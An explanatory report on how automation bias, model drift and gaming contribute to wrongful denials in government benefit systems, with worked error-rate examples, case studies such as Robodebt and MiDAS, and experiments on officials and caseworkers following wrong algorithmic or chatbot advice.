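# Automation bias, model drift and gaming in government benefit decisions

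## What tools do benefit agencies use, and what is a wrongful denial?

Government agencies that pay pensions, child allowances, disability compensation and income support use software at many points in deciding who qualifies. An algorithmic decision tool is software that scores, sorts, checks, summarises or decides claims. Some tools apply fixed rules that people wrote, while others apply a model, which is a statistical formula that a computer derived from past cases. An official usually makes the final decision, at least formally.

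Three failures can lead an agency that uses automated tools to deny benefits to people who qualify. Automation bias means following a tool's output, or missing what it left out, when other available evidence shows the output is wrong. Model drift occurs when a tool becomes less accurate after launch because the claims, the facts behind them or the rules have changed. Gaming means changing a tool's inputs, or the score a claim gets, without changing the facts that should decide the claim.

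### The kinds of tool

The simplest tools put the law into code. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) describes how caseworkers in one Dutch municipality use a rule engine called Avola to assess welfare claims. Avola applies the written conditions for welfare as a set of rules, which legal experts validate, and gives caseworkers a recommendation that they may overrule. Fixed rules suit this kind of screening, while learned models are better at finding patterns in data. *Automated Government Benefits and Welfare Surveillance* (Zajko, 2023) connects this difference with the use of learned models to look for hidden signs of fraud.

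Data matching compares a claimant's record with records that another body holds. In October 2026 the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) issued its first notice requiring banks to identify accounts whose holders may have undeclared savings or may have stayed abroad longer than the rules allow. A match produces a flag, a signal that someone should review, hold or refuse the claim. DWP's *Government unleashes £1.2 billion crackdown as part of anti-fraud drive* describes these flags as grounds for further enquiry, not a sign of wrongdoing.

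A fraud risk score estimates how likely a case is to be fraudulent. DWP has a model that uses past cases to score requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people of working age. New claimants can request an advance to cover their bills until their first regular payment arrives. An employee approves or declines the high-scoring requests. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the employee doesn't see the score or know that the model flagged the case, and DWP mixes in control cases that the model did not select. DWP paid 1.4 million advances in 2024-25. It told Parliament that staff had rejected around 7,000 of the model's high-risk requests over three years.

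Where few people have payslips or tax records, agencies often use a proxy means test, a formula that estimates a household's poverty from visible traits such as housing and assets. Pakistan's largest cash-transfer scheme, the Benazir Income Support Programme, ranks households this way and pays those below a cut-off.

Other tools gather evidence but do not make decisions. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) uses Automated Decision Support, which searches the documents in a veteran's electronic file for key terms and lists the findings by date. The *Automated Decision Support (ADS) Quick Reference Guide* (2022) shows a four-part summary, including a part for documents the software could not review. Government Executive (2026) reported that VA describes the tool as an aid to retrieving information, not a replacement for claims processors. A VA official told Congress in July 2026 that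 a trained employee decides every disability claim. FedScoop's *VA’s AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress* reports that the department was criticised at the same hearing for its wider use of automation. In April, its inspector general had found 8,000 automated pension and fiduciary decisions or letters that omitted favourable findings and had incomplete evidence summaries. That finding concerns a different part of VA and does not establish that anyone lost money, but it shows that an automated document can be flawed because it leaves something out.

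### One claim, from application to appeal

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, pays Child Benefit to around 6.9 million families. *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, describes what happened when HMRC began using travel records to look for claimants who had moved abroad.

When a parent applies for Child Benefit for a first child, HMRC checks their details against data on births, residency and immigration before it pays anything. An applicant who has learned which answers trigger a check can game the system by giving different ones. Once payments start, HMRC may have no further contact with the parent until the child turns 16.

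Some years later she flies from Belfast to Spain and comes home through Dublin and over the land border. The Home Office, the British interior ministry, holds airline data that show a departure but no return, so the data match flags her as possibly living abroad. Drift occurs at this step, where a rule or model turns inputs into a flag. A rule that equates a missing return flight with emigration would become less accurate if more people came home by ferry or train. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and colleagues, in *Bridging the gap*, distinguish a change in the mix of people from a change in how their traits relate to the outcome, and consider the second harder to deal with.

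An official then takes over the case. In a 2024 pilot, experienced HMRC staff first checked UK payroll records for evidence that the claimant was still employed, and this removed 12% of matches before anyone contacted the claimant. When HMRC scaled up in August 2025, it had to use temporary staff. It judged the payroll check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process. Under this procedure, staff suspend the mother's payment at once and write to her for return tickets, a school letter, bank statements and a summary from her doctor. Because she flew to Spain, the letter is 14 pages long and has more than 70 questions.

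If she does not reply within a month, HMRC ends her benefit. If she does reply, an official reviews her documents. Automation bias can affect this review, because an official who trusts the match may discount payslips showing that she worked in Belfast throughout. She can then ask HMRC to look at its decision again, which is called a Mandatory Reconsideration, and after that she can appeal.

HMRC suspended 23,794 claims in this first rollout. By April 2026 it had confirmed 59% of them, or about 14,000, as eligible and 38% as fraudulent or incorrect, with the rest still open. HMRC later let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, so some of those it confirmed as eligible may have moved. It also ended payments to people who never answered, so the 38% may include people who had not moved.

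The airline data never covered the land border, so the match was wrong about travellers like the Belfast mother from the first day, and HMRC had postponed the check most likely to reveal the error. This is enough to explain her case without automation bias, model drift or gaming. When staff brought back a simpler payroll check that autumn, HMRC automatically reinstated 5,327 payments.

### What counts as a wrongful denial

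A wrongful denial happens when an agency refuses, cuts, suspends or delays a payment to an eligible person, or bills them for a debt they do not owe. The Belfast mother is wrongfully denied on the day her money stops, even if HMRC later pays the arrears in full. The harm varies a great deal. DWP puts the median delay one day longer for advances that the model flags and staff then approve than for automatic approvals. In the Child Benefit rollout, HMRC had not finished its enquiries into 7% of the eligible claims by the end of December, two months after it stopped opening new cases.

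Under this definition, eligibility depends on the claimant's actual circumstances, even when the file is wrong or incomplete. British official statistics treat losses differently depending on who made the error. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) puts DWP's underpayments through "official error", meaning the state's own mistakes, at £1.2 billion in 2025-26. It puts "unfulfilled eligibility", where claimants receive less than they qualify for because of their own errors, at £3.7 billion. The auditors regard the £3.7 billion as regular spending because claimants have no legal right to more until they report the change or supply the evidence. By that reasoning, a mother who never opened HMRC's letter had no legal right to the money she lost. Under the definition used here, she is still eligible and her loss is a wrongful denial.

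### Error rates and a worked example

Two rates describe how well a tool separates proper claims from improper ones. Sensitivity is the share of improper claims that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of proper claims that it flags. If the tool produces a score, the agency chooses a threshold, and the tool flags every claim that scores above it. Lowering the threshold flags more improper claims but also more proper ones, so an agency can nearly always raise sensitivity if it accepts more false positives.

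How likely a flagged claim is to be improper also depends on the base rate, the share of all claims that are improper. Official figures are only a rough guide to this rate because they measure money, not claims. According to the National Audit Office, DWP overpaid 8.5% of Universal Credit spending and 0.2% of State Pension spending in 2025-26. HMRC's estimate of Child Benefit overpayments for the previous year was 2.0% of spending.

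Suppose an agency handles 100,000 claims, of which 2% are improper, and its tool has a sensitivity of 60% and a false positive rate of 5%.

| | Improper claims | Proper claims | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,200 | 4,900 | 6,100 |
| Not flagged | 800 | 93,100 | 93,900 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

The tool flags only one proper claim in twenty, but four in five of its flags are false because proper claims outnumber improper ones by 49 to 1. If 8.5% of claims were improper, the same tool would produce 5,100 correct flags and 4,575 false ones, so slightly more than half would be correct.

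Reviewers then look at the flags. Say that they uphold 90% of the correct ones, which makes 1,080 justified denials. If they also uphold 10% of the false ones, they wrongly deny 490 people. If they uphold 40%, they wrongly deny 1,960, and almost two denials in three fall on someone who qualified. The software is identical in both cases. The share of false flags that the reviewer turns into a denial is the wrongful uphold rate, and it completes the formula:

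wrongful denials = claims × share proper × false positive rate × wrongful uphold rate

With the lower uphold rate, that is 100,000 × 0.98 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 490.

These numbers are illustrative, and real ones are hard to find. When the Dutch municipality had to state Avola's error rate in an impact assessment, it answered that error "is so marginal that no number can be attached to it", as quoted by de Troya and colleagues. Agencies and researchers do sometimes publish the share of reviews that find something wrong. In HMRC's pilot it was 61%. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports that researchers at the Administrative Fairness Lab put it at 21% for DWP's Targeted Case Reviews of Universal Credit, and that the department is now testing a machine-learning model to select claims for these reviews. The invented tool's 20% is close to the 21% for DWP's reviews.

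The invented tool is not especially poor either. The claims it flags are about ten times as likely to be improper as claims picked at random, whereas DWP rates its advances model at around three times as effective as a random control group. DWP has also found that its model works less well than expected. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, reports that the model was more likely to refer requests from claimants aged 35 and over, and that those referrals were less likely to be correct. DWP plans to retrain the model. Drift could produce this pattern, but so could a flaw present since launch.

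Automation bias raises the wrongful uphold rate. Drift can raise the false positive rate, lower sensitivity, or both. Gaming lowers sensitivity at first, because it helps improper claims avoid detection, and it raises the false positive rate if the agency responds by lowering its threshold. The number of wrongful denials depends on the false positive rate multiplied by the wrongful uphold rate, so moderate increases in both produce a large increase in wrongful denials. If the false positive rate doubles to 10% while reviewers uphold 40% of false flags, the agency wrongly denies 3,920 people, eight times the original 490.

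The formula covers only flagged claims, so it leaves out the eligible person whom an official turns down without any prompt from software, and the veteran whose claim fails because a summary omitted a helpful document without raising a flag. It also counts a false flag as harmless once the reviewer clears it, which is true only if payments continue during the review. Where staff suspend payment as soon as they open an enquiry, as HMRC's did in 2025, the wrongful uphold rate is in effect 100% during the review, because all 4,900 people with false flags lose their payments. The review then affects only how long they go without the money. The National Audit Office reports that since March 2026 HMRC has given Child Benefit claimants a month to prove their eligibility before it suspends payments.

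## What caused the best-known wrongful denials?

A tool was wrong from the start if its rules, data or code would have produced the same errors on the first day's claims. HMRC's travel match is an example. Testing before launch could have found this kind of fault. If a tool was accurate at first and got worse, only checks after launch could have found the problem. Automation bias can occur in either case.

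Much of what the public knows about automated benefit denials comes from five cases. In all five, the evidence points mainly to faults present at launch or to harsh rules that people wrote. Officials' trust in the output may have added to the harm in some cases, but drift is not a proven cause of any.

### Robodebt

Robodebt is the popular name for a debt-collection system that Australia's Department of Human Services ran from July 2015 to November 2019. Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, and claimants reported those earnings as they went along. The department also had annual income figures from the tax office. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the system spread the annual figure evenly over the year's fortnights, compared the result with what the person had reported, and invited the person to explain any gap.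 If the person could not, the department demanded repayment.

A single casual worker without children might stay on one employer's books all year, earning A$1,600 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and getting no shifts for the other 13. While she has no shifts, she claims Newstart Allowance, then the main unemployment payment, and truthfully reports no income. Services Australia's *A guide to Australian Government payments* gives the rates for January 2016. The full payment was A$523.40 a fortnight. The first A$102 of income did not reduce the payment, but each dollar from A$102 to A$252 reduced it by 50 cents and each dollar above A$252 by 60 cents.

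Her annual income of A$20,800 averages A$800 a fortnight. At that income, the payment falls by 0.50 × 150 + 0.60 × 548, or A$403.80.

| Each fortnight on Newstart | Actual | Averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Income | A$0 | A$800 |
| Reduction in payment | A$0 | A$403.80 |
| Correct payment | A$523.40 | A$119.60 |
| "Overpayment" over 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$5,249.40 |

The department could add a 10% recovery fee, which brings the bill to A$5,774.34. She owes nothing.

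Averaging could also hide a real debt. Someone on Newstart all year who earned A$200 in alternate fortnights and never reported it should have lost A$49 each time, or A$637 in total. Their average income is A$100 a fortnight, under the A$102 limit, so no debt appears. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's report on the scheme, *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), confirmed that averaging favoured some people and overstated the debts of others. The department told the Ombudsman it had not modelled how many debts would be too high.

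Uneven earnings were normal. An Austaxpolicy article, based on its author's evidence to the later royal commission, reports that only around 5% of Newstart recipients with income, and under 3% of those on youth payments, had a stable income across the financial year.

Deanna Amato, who brought the test case that ended the scheme, had worked full time for half the year and then claimed a student payment. According to Victoria Legal Aid, which represented her, the department sent eight letters to an old address, raised a debt of A$2,754 and took her tax refund of A$1,709.87. After she sued, it asked her former employer and her bank for the real figures and found that it had overpaid her A$1.48.

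The department had always had the power to ask employers for pay details. Each year, its staff used to investigate by hand about 20,000 of the riskiest discrepancies, out of roughly 300,000. Under Robodebt, it planned 783,000 interventions in 2016-17, stopped asking employers and left claimants to find payslips that could be six or seven years old. If a claimant did not reply, no reviewer checked the flag, so every false flag in those cases was upheld.

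Staff who reviewed cases sometimes got them wrong too. Glenn describes Ms H, who left a job in November 2010 and sent in bank statements and an employment contract. A compliance officer still decided she had worked there all year, as the tax data implied. Her debt of A$5,874.53 later fell to zero. This looks like automation bias, but the department called it an error and nobody established why the officer made it.

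Officials had plenty of warning. Lawyers in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, advised in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. By the end of May 2017, a tribunal had rejected averaging in about 29 decisions, which the government neither followed nor appealed. Tribunals corrected only 0.05% of Robodebt errors, according to Carney (2023) in *The Automated Welfare State*. Glenn had accepted by the end of May 2017 that the debts were accurate on the information the department held. The National Anti-Corruption Commission has since found that one official intentionally misled the Department of Social Services in 2015, while the proposal was on its way to Cabinet, and that another intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation in 2017. It cleared four others, including the minister who took the proposal forward.

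The government conceded Amato's case in November 2019, more than four years after the scheme's launch. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), which approved the first class-action settlement, put the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, raised against about 433,000 people. The department had collected A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Some of the 433,000 had been overpaid, so the number who owed nothing is smaller. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* records that the court approved a further A$475 million in compensation in June 2026.

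### MiDAS

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, decided whether people qualified for unemployment benefits and whether those already paid had committed fraud. From October 2013 to August 2015, it made many of the fraud findings with no human involved. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals case, claimants alleged that the system spread a quarter's earnings evenly across its weeks, much as Robodebt did with a year's earnings, and treated a missed deadline for an online questionnaire as grounds for a fraud finding.

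The data were also poor. Government Technology reports that the system assessed claims going back to 2007 and that records converted from the older system caused problems, which many judges hearing appeals mentioned.

Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reports that state officials had reviewed 22,427 of the 53,633 cases that the system had flagged as fraud, and had found no fraud in 20,965 of them. This is the source of the well-known 93% error rate. That rate applies to the cases that the computer decided alone, although The Contrarian's *The Algorithm Said No* and others quote it for all of the system's flags.

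About 28,000 other findings had some human involvement. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (May 2017) reported that reviewers had reversed about 47.5% of the findings they had examined that year. If that rate held for all 28,000, roughly two thirds of the two groups' combined findings were wrong.

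Findings that involved staff were therefore wrong less often, but close to half of them were still mistaken. The figures don't show whether automation bias caused those errors, because they leave out the people whom staff cleared at the time, and without them nobody can work out the wrongful uphold rate. The agency also didn't assign cases to staff at random, so the cases that staff handled may have been stronger to begin with.

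Each error was very expensive because state law set penalties at 400% of the disputed sum. The agency's managers told the Associated Press (2017) that they could not lower the penalties on their own authority. Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* reports that more than 1,000 people declared bankruptcy. Many of the accused had little chance to object in time. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the state auditor found that the agency had not given the accused proper notice in 2014, and that fraud findings survived only 8% of appeals.

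Local television reports, a lawsuit and the auditor exposed the problem during 2015 and 2016. The agency began requiring trained staff to review every potential fraud case in August 2015, 22 months after the automatic findings began. By August 2017 it was refunding more than $20.8 million, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). A further $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people came only in 2024.

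### The Arkansas home-care algorithm

Arkansas pays for carers to help disabled people at home through Medicaid, the US public health programme for people who are poor or disabled. Nurses used their judgement to set each person's weekly hours until 2016, when the state introduced an algorithm. A nurse then filled in a long questionnaire, and the algorithm sorted the person into a category of need, which fixed their hours. *What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care* (Lecher, 2018), an investigation for The Verge, describes the case of Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy. Her hours fell from 56 a week to 32 although her condition had not improved, and the nurse who assessed her could not change the result.

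Litigation revealed two faults. The software company had installed a version of the algorithm that did not account for diabetes, and it had coded cerebral palsy incorrectly, which gave wrong results for hundreds of people. Both errors were in the code from the start. Correct code would still have cut some people's hours, because the state had chosen how many hours each category received. Dobbs's loss could have come from that choice or from the coding errors.

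Legal aid lawyers won in court in 2018, more than two years after the change. The state judge ruled that Arkansas had not given the public proper notice of the new method, and did not decide whether the algorithm measured need accurately.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority pays working parents an allowance towards childcare fees. In 2013 the press exposed a fraud ring that had brought people from Bulgaria to claim Dutch allowances, and politicians demanded a crackdown. *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), the report of a parliamentary inquiry, describes how fraud teams responded by stopping payments to whole groups of parents because they had used the same childminding agency. A parent who could not show that she had paid her own small share of the fees had to repay the entire year's allowance, often tens of thousands of euros.

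The authority also used a model that learned from past cases and scored applications for risk. Officials examined those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that one of the model's risk factors was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and that officials were not told why a score was high. This makes automation bias more likely, since a reviewer who does not know why an application was flagged has little to check. Neither report measured whether officials deferred to the scores.

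The model accounts for only part of the affair. Fraud teams selected many of the families without using it, and the repayment rule would have ruined parents financially however the authority had found them. That rule was the tax authority's interpretation of the law, which the country's highest administrative court upheld until October 2019.

In 2017, the national ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of about 230 families, three years after the authority had stopped their payments. Journalists and members of parliament then pursued the matter. The Dutch government resigned in January 2021, and Bill Shorten (2021), an Australian opposition politician, soon drew a contrast with Australia. The Dutch state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

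### The Deloitte-built Medicaid systems

At least 25 US states have hired the consulting firm Deloitte to build or run the systems that decide who gets Medicaid and other benefits. Medicaid has many ways to qualify, each with its own income rules, so the software has to test a person against the right one. KFF Health News' *'I just wanted to give up'*, an investigation from July 2026, found that Michigan's system had directed disabled people into more limited coverage or denied them coverage altogether.

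Marie Noon, a disabled woman who works, applied for benefits in August 2025. Michigan has a scheme for disabled people who work, and the state should count only half of some disabled applicants' earnings. The state refused her because the system had not registered her disability and showed her income as too high. When she phoned, staff did not know the scheme existed. A lawyer got the decision overturned but could not get a meeting with officials to find out what had gone wrong.

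Deloitte says it found "no system anomalies causing routine denials" for disabled people, and stresses that the states own the systems and specify how they work. Michigan's health department says it knows of no widespread problem. Noon's case alone can't disprove either statement, because one missing entry in one file would produce the same denial. The evidence from Tennessee is stronger. Claimants there sued in 2020, alleging that the state's system did not reliably test for several disability categories, and in 2024 a federal judge ruled that Tennessee had broken federal law and violated the US Constitution. Deloitte was not a defendant. KFF Health News found similar problems in Texas. An opinion piece in The Contrarian cites legal aid lawyers' estimate that the Texas system wrongly denied thousands of people, but there is no official count.

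### Which causes the evidence supports

| Case | What was wrong at launch | Evidence of automation bias |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | The rule: annual income cannot show fortnightly income | A few individual reviews |
| MiDAS | Data from old records and, allegedly, the rule | Possible in cases that staff handled |
| Arkansas | Code errors, on top of a policy that cut hours | None: nurses had no power to change the result |
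| Dutch childcare benefits | A harsh repayment rule and the use of nationality in scoring | Conditions that favour it, no measurement |
| Deloitte systems | Apparently the code or its specification; disputed in Michigan | Little: staff lacked the knowledge to check |

Automation bias can occur only when an official has other evidence and the power to act on it. In most of these cases, the agency had removed the official, the evidence or the power, so they are poor evidence of how strong the bias is. Better evidence comes from experiments, such as one with Dutch civil servants, and from studies of offices where people still make the decisions, such as those that handle US veterans' claims.

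The senior officials behind Robodebt kept it running against legal advice and tribunal rulings, which is hard to describe as misplaced trust in a computer. Carney writes that the government "gamed" the tribunals. He means that it undermined them as a check, which is different from gaming a tool by manipulating its inputs.

No one has shown that gaming of that kind made any of the five tools less accurate, but fear of fraud shaped three of them. In the Netherlands, a real fraud led to rules that affected parents who had nothing to do with it. Australia built Robodebt to recover money from people it suspected of under-reporting their earnings, and expected large savings. Michigan combined automatic fraud findings with fourfold penalties two years after the state restricted eligibility. Steve Gray, who advocated for claimants before he ran the agency, told Bridge Michigan that the low share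 of jobless people receiving benefits was "baked into the system". Arkansas and the Deloitte systems don't fit this pattern because their errors concerned levels of need and categories of eligibility.

Drift might be missing from the list because it is rare or because nobody looked for it. For Robodebt, there is evidence against it. A fixed rule loses accuracy only if the law or people's lives change, and Austaxpolicy reports that the share of casual workers whose pay varies had been broadly stable since 2008, so averaging was about as wrong in 2015 as in 2019. The MiDAS records look more like drift because some were years out of date, but they were already old when the system began to use them.

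There is much less evidence about tools that learn from past cases. To prove drift, an agency needs a measure of accuracy at launch and a comparable one later. Australia's department had no estimate of how often its debts were too high, and Michigan published its first large review more than a year after it had ended fully automatic findings. DWP's advances model performed worse than expected, but because the early figures are missing, it is unclear whether drift was the cause.

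Faults that were there from the start are also more likely to become public the way these cases did. A single wrong rule affects everyone in the same way, so one test case like Amato's can bring down the whole scheme. If a tool's false positive rate rises from 5% to 8% over three years, a court has no single wrong rule to reject, and each person harmed sees only one mistaken letter.

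## Do officials follow a recommendation that is wrong?

Officials sometimes follow wrong recommendations. Caseworkers who receive wrong advice from a chatbot make more mistakes than caseworkers who receive none. But child protection staff in one American county often overruled risk scores that a software fault had distorted, even when they needed a supervisor's permission to do so.

### Commission and omission

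Automation bias can cause two kinds of mistake. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes a commission error as acting on a wrong recommendation without considering evidence against it. An omission error is missing a problem, or failing to act on it, because the tool did not flag it.

An official makes a commission error by ending a mother's Child Benefit because of a false travel match, even though her payslips are on the desk. It is an omission error if an official refuses a veteran's claim because a software summary left out a helpful medical report and the official never opened the full file. With a fraud flag, only commission errors cause wrongful denials, since an omission error lets an improper claim through. With a summary, though, an omission error can lead an official to reject an eligible person's whole claim.

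Much of the early research came from aviation. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the other instruments were always right. People without the computer did better at monitoring. Those with it missed events that it did not report, and followed its recommendations even when the instruments contradicted them.

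Psychologists have suggested that people may follow a wrong recommendation because they assume the machine's judgment is better than their own, or because relying on it saves them the effort of finding and weighing evidence. Both explanations seem plausible in a benefits office with a long queue of claims, although the evidence in a claim file is rarely as clear as the reading on a cockpit instrument.

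### How to measure over-reliance

A fair measure of automation bias needs a comparison group:

automation bias = error rate when the tool is wrong − error rate of people deciding the same cases without the tool

In the earlier worked example, reviewers who upheld 40% of 4,900 false flags wrongly denied 1,960 people. Suppose that other officials, reading the same files without flags, would have refused 25% of those claims because the documents were confusing or incomplete. Automation bias is then 15 percentage points and accounts for 735 of the denials. The other 1,225 are mistakes that officials would have made without the flags.

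Agreement with the tool is a much poorer measure of automation bias, since high agreement could mean either that people deferred or that the advice was good. If an official and a tool each get 90% of yes-or-no decisions right, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on 82% of cases without seeing each other's answers (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, nevertheless measures automation bias by how often participants agreed with the AI.

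Some researchers ask people for an answer before they see the advice and again afterwards. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares people at the US Military Academy with the general public, participants classified an aircraft as friendly or hostile, saw a recommendation from a human or an algorithm, and could then change their answer. A control group received no recommendation. This design shows who switched from a right answer to a wrong one. It may understate the bias in a benefits office, because people who have already given an answer have a reason to defend it, whereas a reviewer usually sees the flag before forming a judgment.

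*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a study with a similar design. Medical experts estimated whether the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above or below 25%, then saw an AI estimate. In 560 assessments, they changed their answer to match the AI's 67 times, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and replacing a right answer with a wrong one in 38. The paper gives the rate of automation bias as about 7%, which is 38 out of 560. However, the 560 include assessments where the AI was right, so the rate when it was wrong must be higher.

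### The Dutch experiments

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports the best-known test with civil servants. It was one of three experiments in the Netherlands, and the other two were with ordinary citizens.

Each participant played a member of a school board that had to let one of three new teachers go. Participants saw a short written evaluation of each teacher by a human resources officer, along with a score from 1 to 10 that predicted the teacher's performance. The researchers told some participants, chosen at random, that an algorithm had produced the score, and told the rest that consultants had. Both groups read that the score was 95% accurate. The teacher with the lowest score, a 4, never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to decide which source to believe.

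| Participants | Date | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens | February 2020 | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 citizens | March 2020 | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants | February 2021 | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Among citizens, the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The civil servants were significantly less likely to follow the algorithm than to follow the consultants, which is the opposite of automation bias as Alon-Barkat and Busuioc defined it. In every group, more than three quarters of participants dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation.

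The experiments compared algorithmic advice with human advice to test whether people defer to algorithms in particular. That is a reasonable question, but a claimant who loses money because an official trusted a wrong score loses just as much if the official would also have trusted a wrong consultant. Without a group that saw no score, the experiments can't show how many people the score misled.

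The detailed results suggest that very few participants deferred to the algorithm's score. In the first experiment, 11.5% of those shown the score dismissed the teacher who scored lowest, but 11.2% dismissed the teacher who had neither the lowest score nor the worst evaluation. Since almost as many people chose a teacher whom neither source singled out, many of those who appeared to follow the score may have had other reasons or chosen carelessly. The score also wasn't clearly wrong, because it conflicted with one short paragraph of text and participants had been told to expect it to be right 19 times out of 20.

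### Advice that fits a stereotype

The second and third experiments also tested selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype or prior belief. For some participants, the researchers gave the lowest-scoring teacher the surname El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. They analysed only the answers of participants of Dutch descent.

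| Share dismissing the lowest-scoring teacher | Algorithm, Dutch name | Algorithm, Moroccan name | Consultants, Dutch name | Consultants, Moroccan name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 792 citizens | 10.6% | 11.6% | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| 1,203 civil servants | 5.9% | 2.7% | 10.7% | 7.1% |

Across both kinds of advice, citizens dismissed the Moroccan-Dutch teacher 12.3% of the time and the Dutch teacher 8.6% of the time. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc treat this as evidence of selective adherence to both human and algorithmic advice. The evidence for algorithms is weak, because the gap was one percentage point with the algorithm. It was almost seven with the consultants, although the difference between the two gaps could be due to chance. The combined result is statistically significant on the one-sided test the researchers had planned (p = 0.042), but not on a two-sided test (p = 0.083).

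The civil servants showed the reverse pattern and were less likely to dismiss the Moroccan-Dutch teacher. They took part weeks after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits affair, and a third of them mentioned the affair when asked for an example of how public bodies use algorithms. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% followed the consultants, a difference that could be due to chance. This fits the researchers' view that the scandal had made officials wary. The researchers also accept that civil servants answering a survey on a government-linked panel may have wanted to appear unprejudiced. Either way, the third experiment is poor evidence of how Dutch officials behaved before the scandal or behave now.

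American research on bail and sentencing gives more reason for concern. Green and Chen (2019) asked members of the public to predict reoffending from details of arrests, with or without a risk score. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc report that the participants followed the score more closely when it predicted high risk for a Black defendant or low risk for a white one. Albright (2019) found a similar pattern among judges in Kentucky, who overrode a recommended default in favour of harsher bail conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones.

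But human discretion can also reduce a disparity. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes research by Cheng and colleagues on child protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The staff's judgement narrowed the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children from 20% under the algorithm alone to 9%. So selective adherence is a risk, but whether it widens or narrows a disparity depends on the office and its staff.

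### Caseworkers with a chatbot

A more recent experiment, *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026), includes the group that the Dutch experiments lack. It tested 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles, who help people apply for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the American food-aid scheme often called food stamps, but do not decide claims.

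Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about the scheme's rules, such as whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. Thirty-one caseworkers worked without help, and the other 94 saw a suggestion from a simulated chatbot with every question. The researchers prepared right and wrong suggestions in advance so they could set the chatbot's accuracy between 53% and 100%.

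The study measured the effect of bad advice by comparing answers to the 35 questions for which at least some caseworkers had seen a wrong suggestion. Without a chatbot, caseworkers answered 38% of these correctly. A wrong suggestion lowered that by 18 percentage points. In the formula above, automation bias is the 18-point rise in the error rate, from 62% to about 80%. Attributing the whole 80% to the chatbot would overstate the error it caused by a factor of more than four.

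Wrong suggestions did the most damage on easy questions, where they cut accuracy by about two thirds. Caseworkers missed questions that most of their colleagues answered correctly unaided. Only four of the 35 questions were easy, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain, but ignorance of the rules alone would not easily explain it.

Caseworkers also couldn't tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between the chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. They said they followed about 70% of its suggestions, and this share did not change noticeably with the chatbot's quality.

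Even so, the chatbot helped overall. Caseworkers with the least accurate versions, which were right 53% to 73% of the time, scored 57%, against 49% for those without one. This is because correct suggestions helped more than wrong ones hurt. On the 35 questions, a correct suggestion raised accuracy from 38% to 73% and a wrong one lowered it to about 20%. If those effects stayed the same whatever the chatbot's overall quality, it would need to be right only about a third of the time for caseworkers to break even:

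(38 − 20) ÷ (73 − 20) = 0.34

The break-even point is much higher for people who are already good at the task. For example, if claims officials are right 90% of the time alone, 95% with correct advice and 60% with wrong advice, a tool must be right at least 86% of the time to improve their accuracy. An agency therefore can't assume that a tool that helped struggling staff will also help experienced ones.

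Officials can also make the opposite mistake of ignoring good advice, which researchers loosely call algorithm aversion. The term originally meant avoiding a tool after seeing it make mistakes, even if it still does better than a person. Gosciak and colleagues found that caseworkers got only 65% of the hardest questions right even when all of their chatbot's answers were correct. Under-reliance can also hurt claimants, for example when an official rejects a tool's correct finding that someone qualifies.

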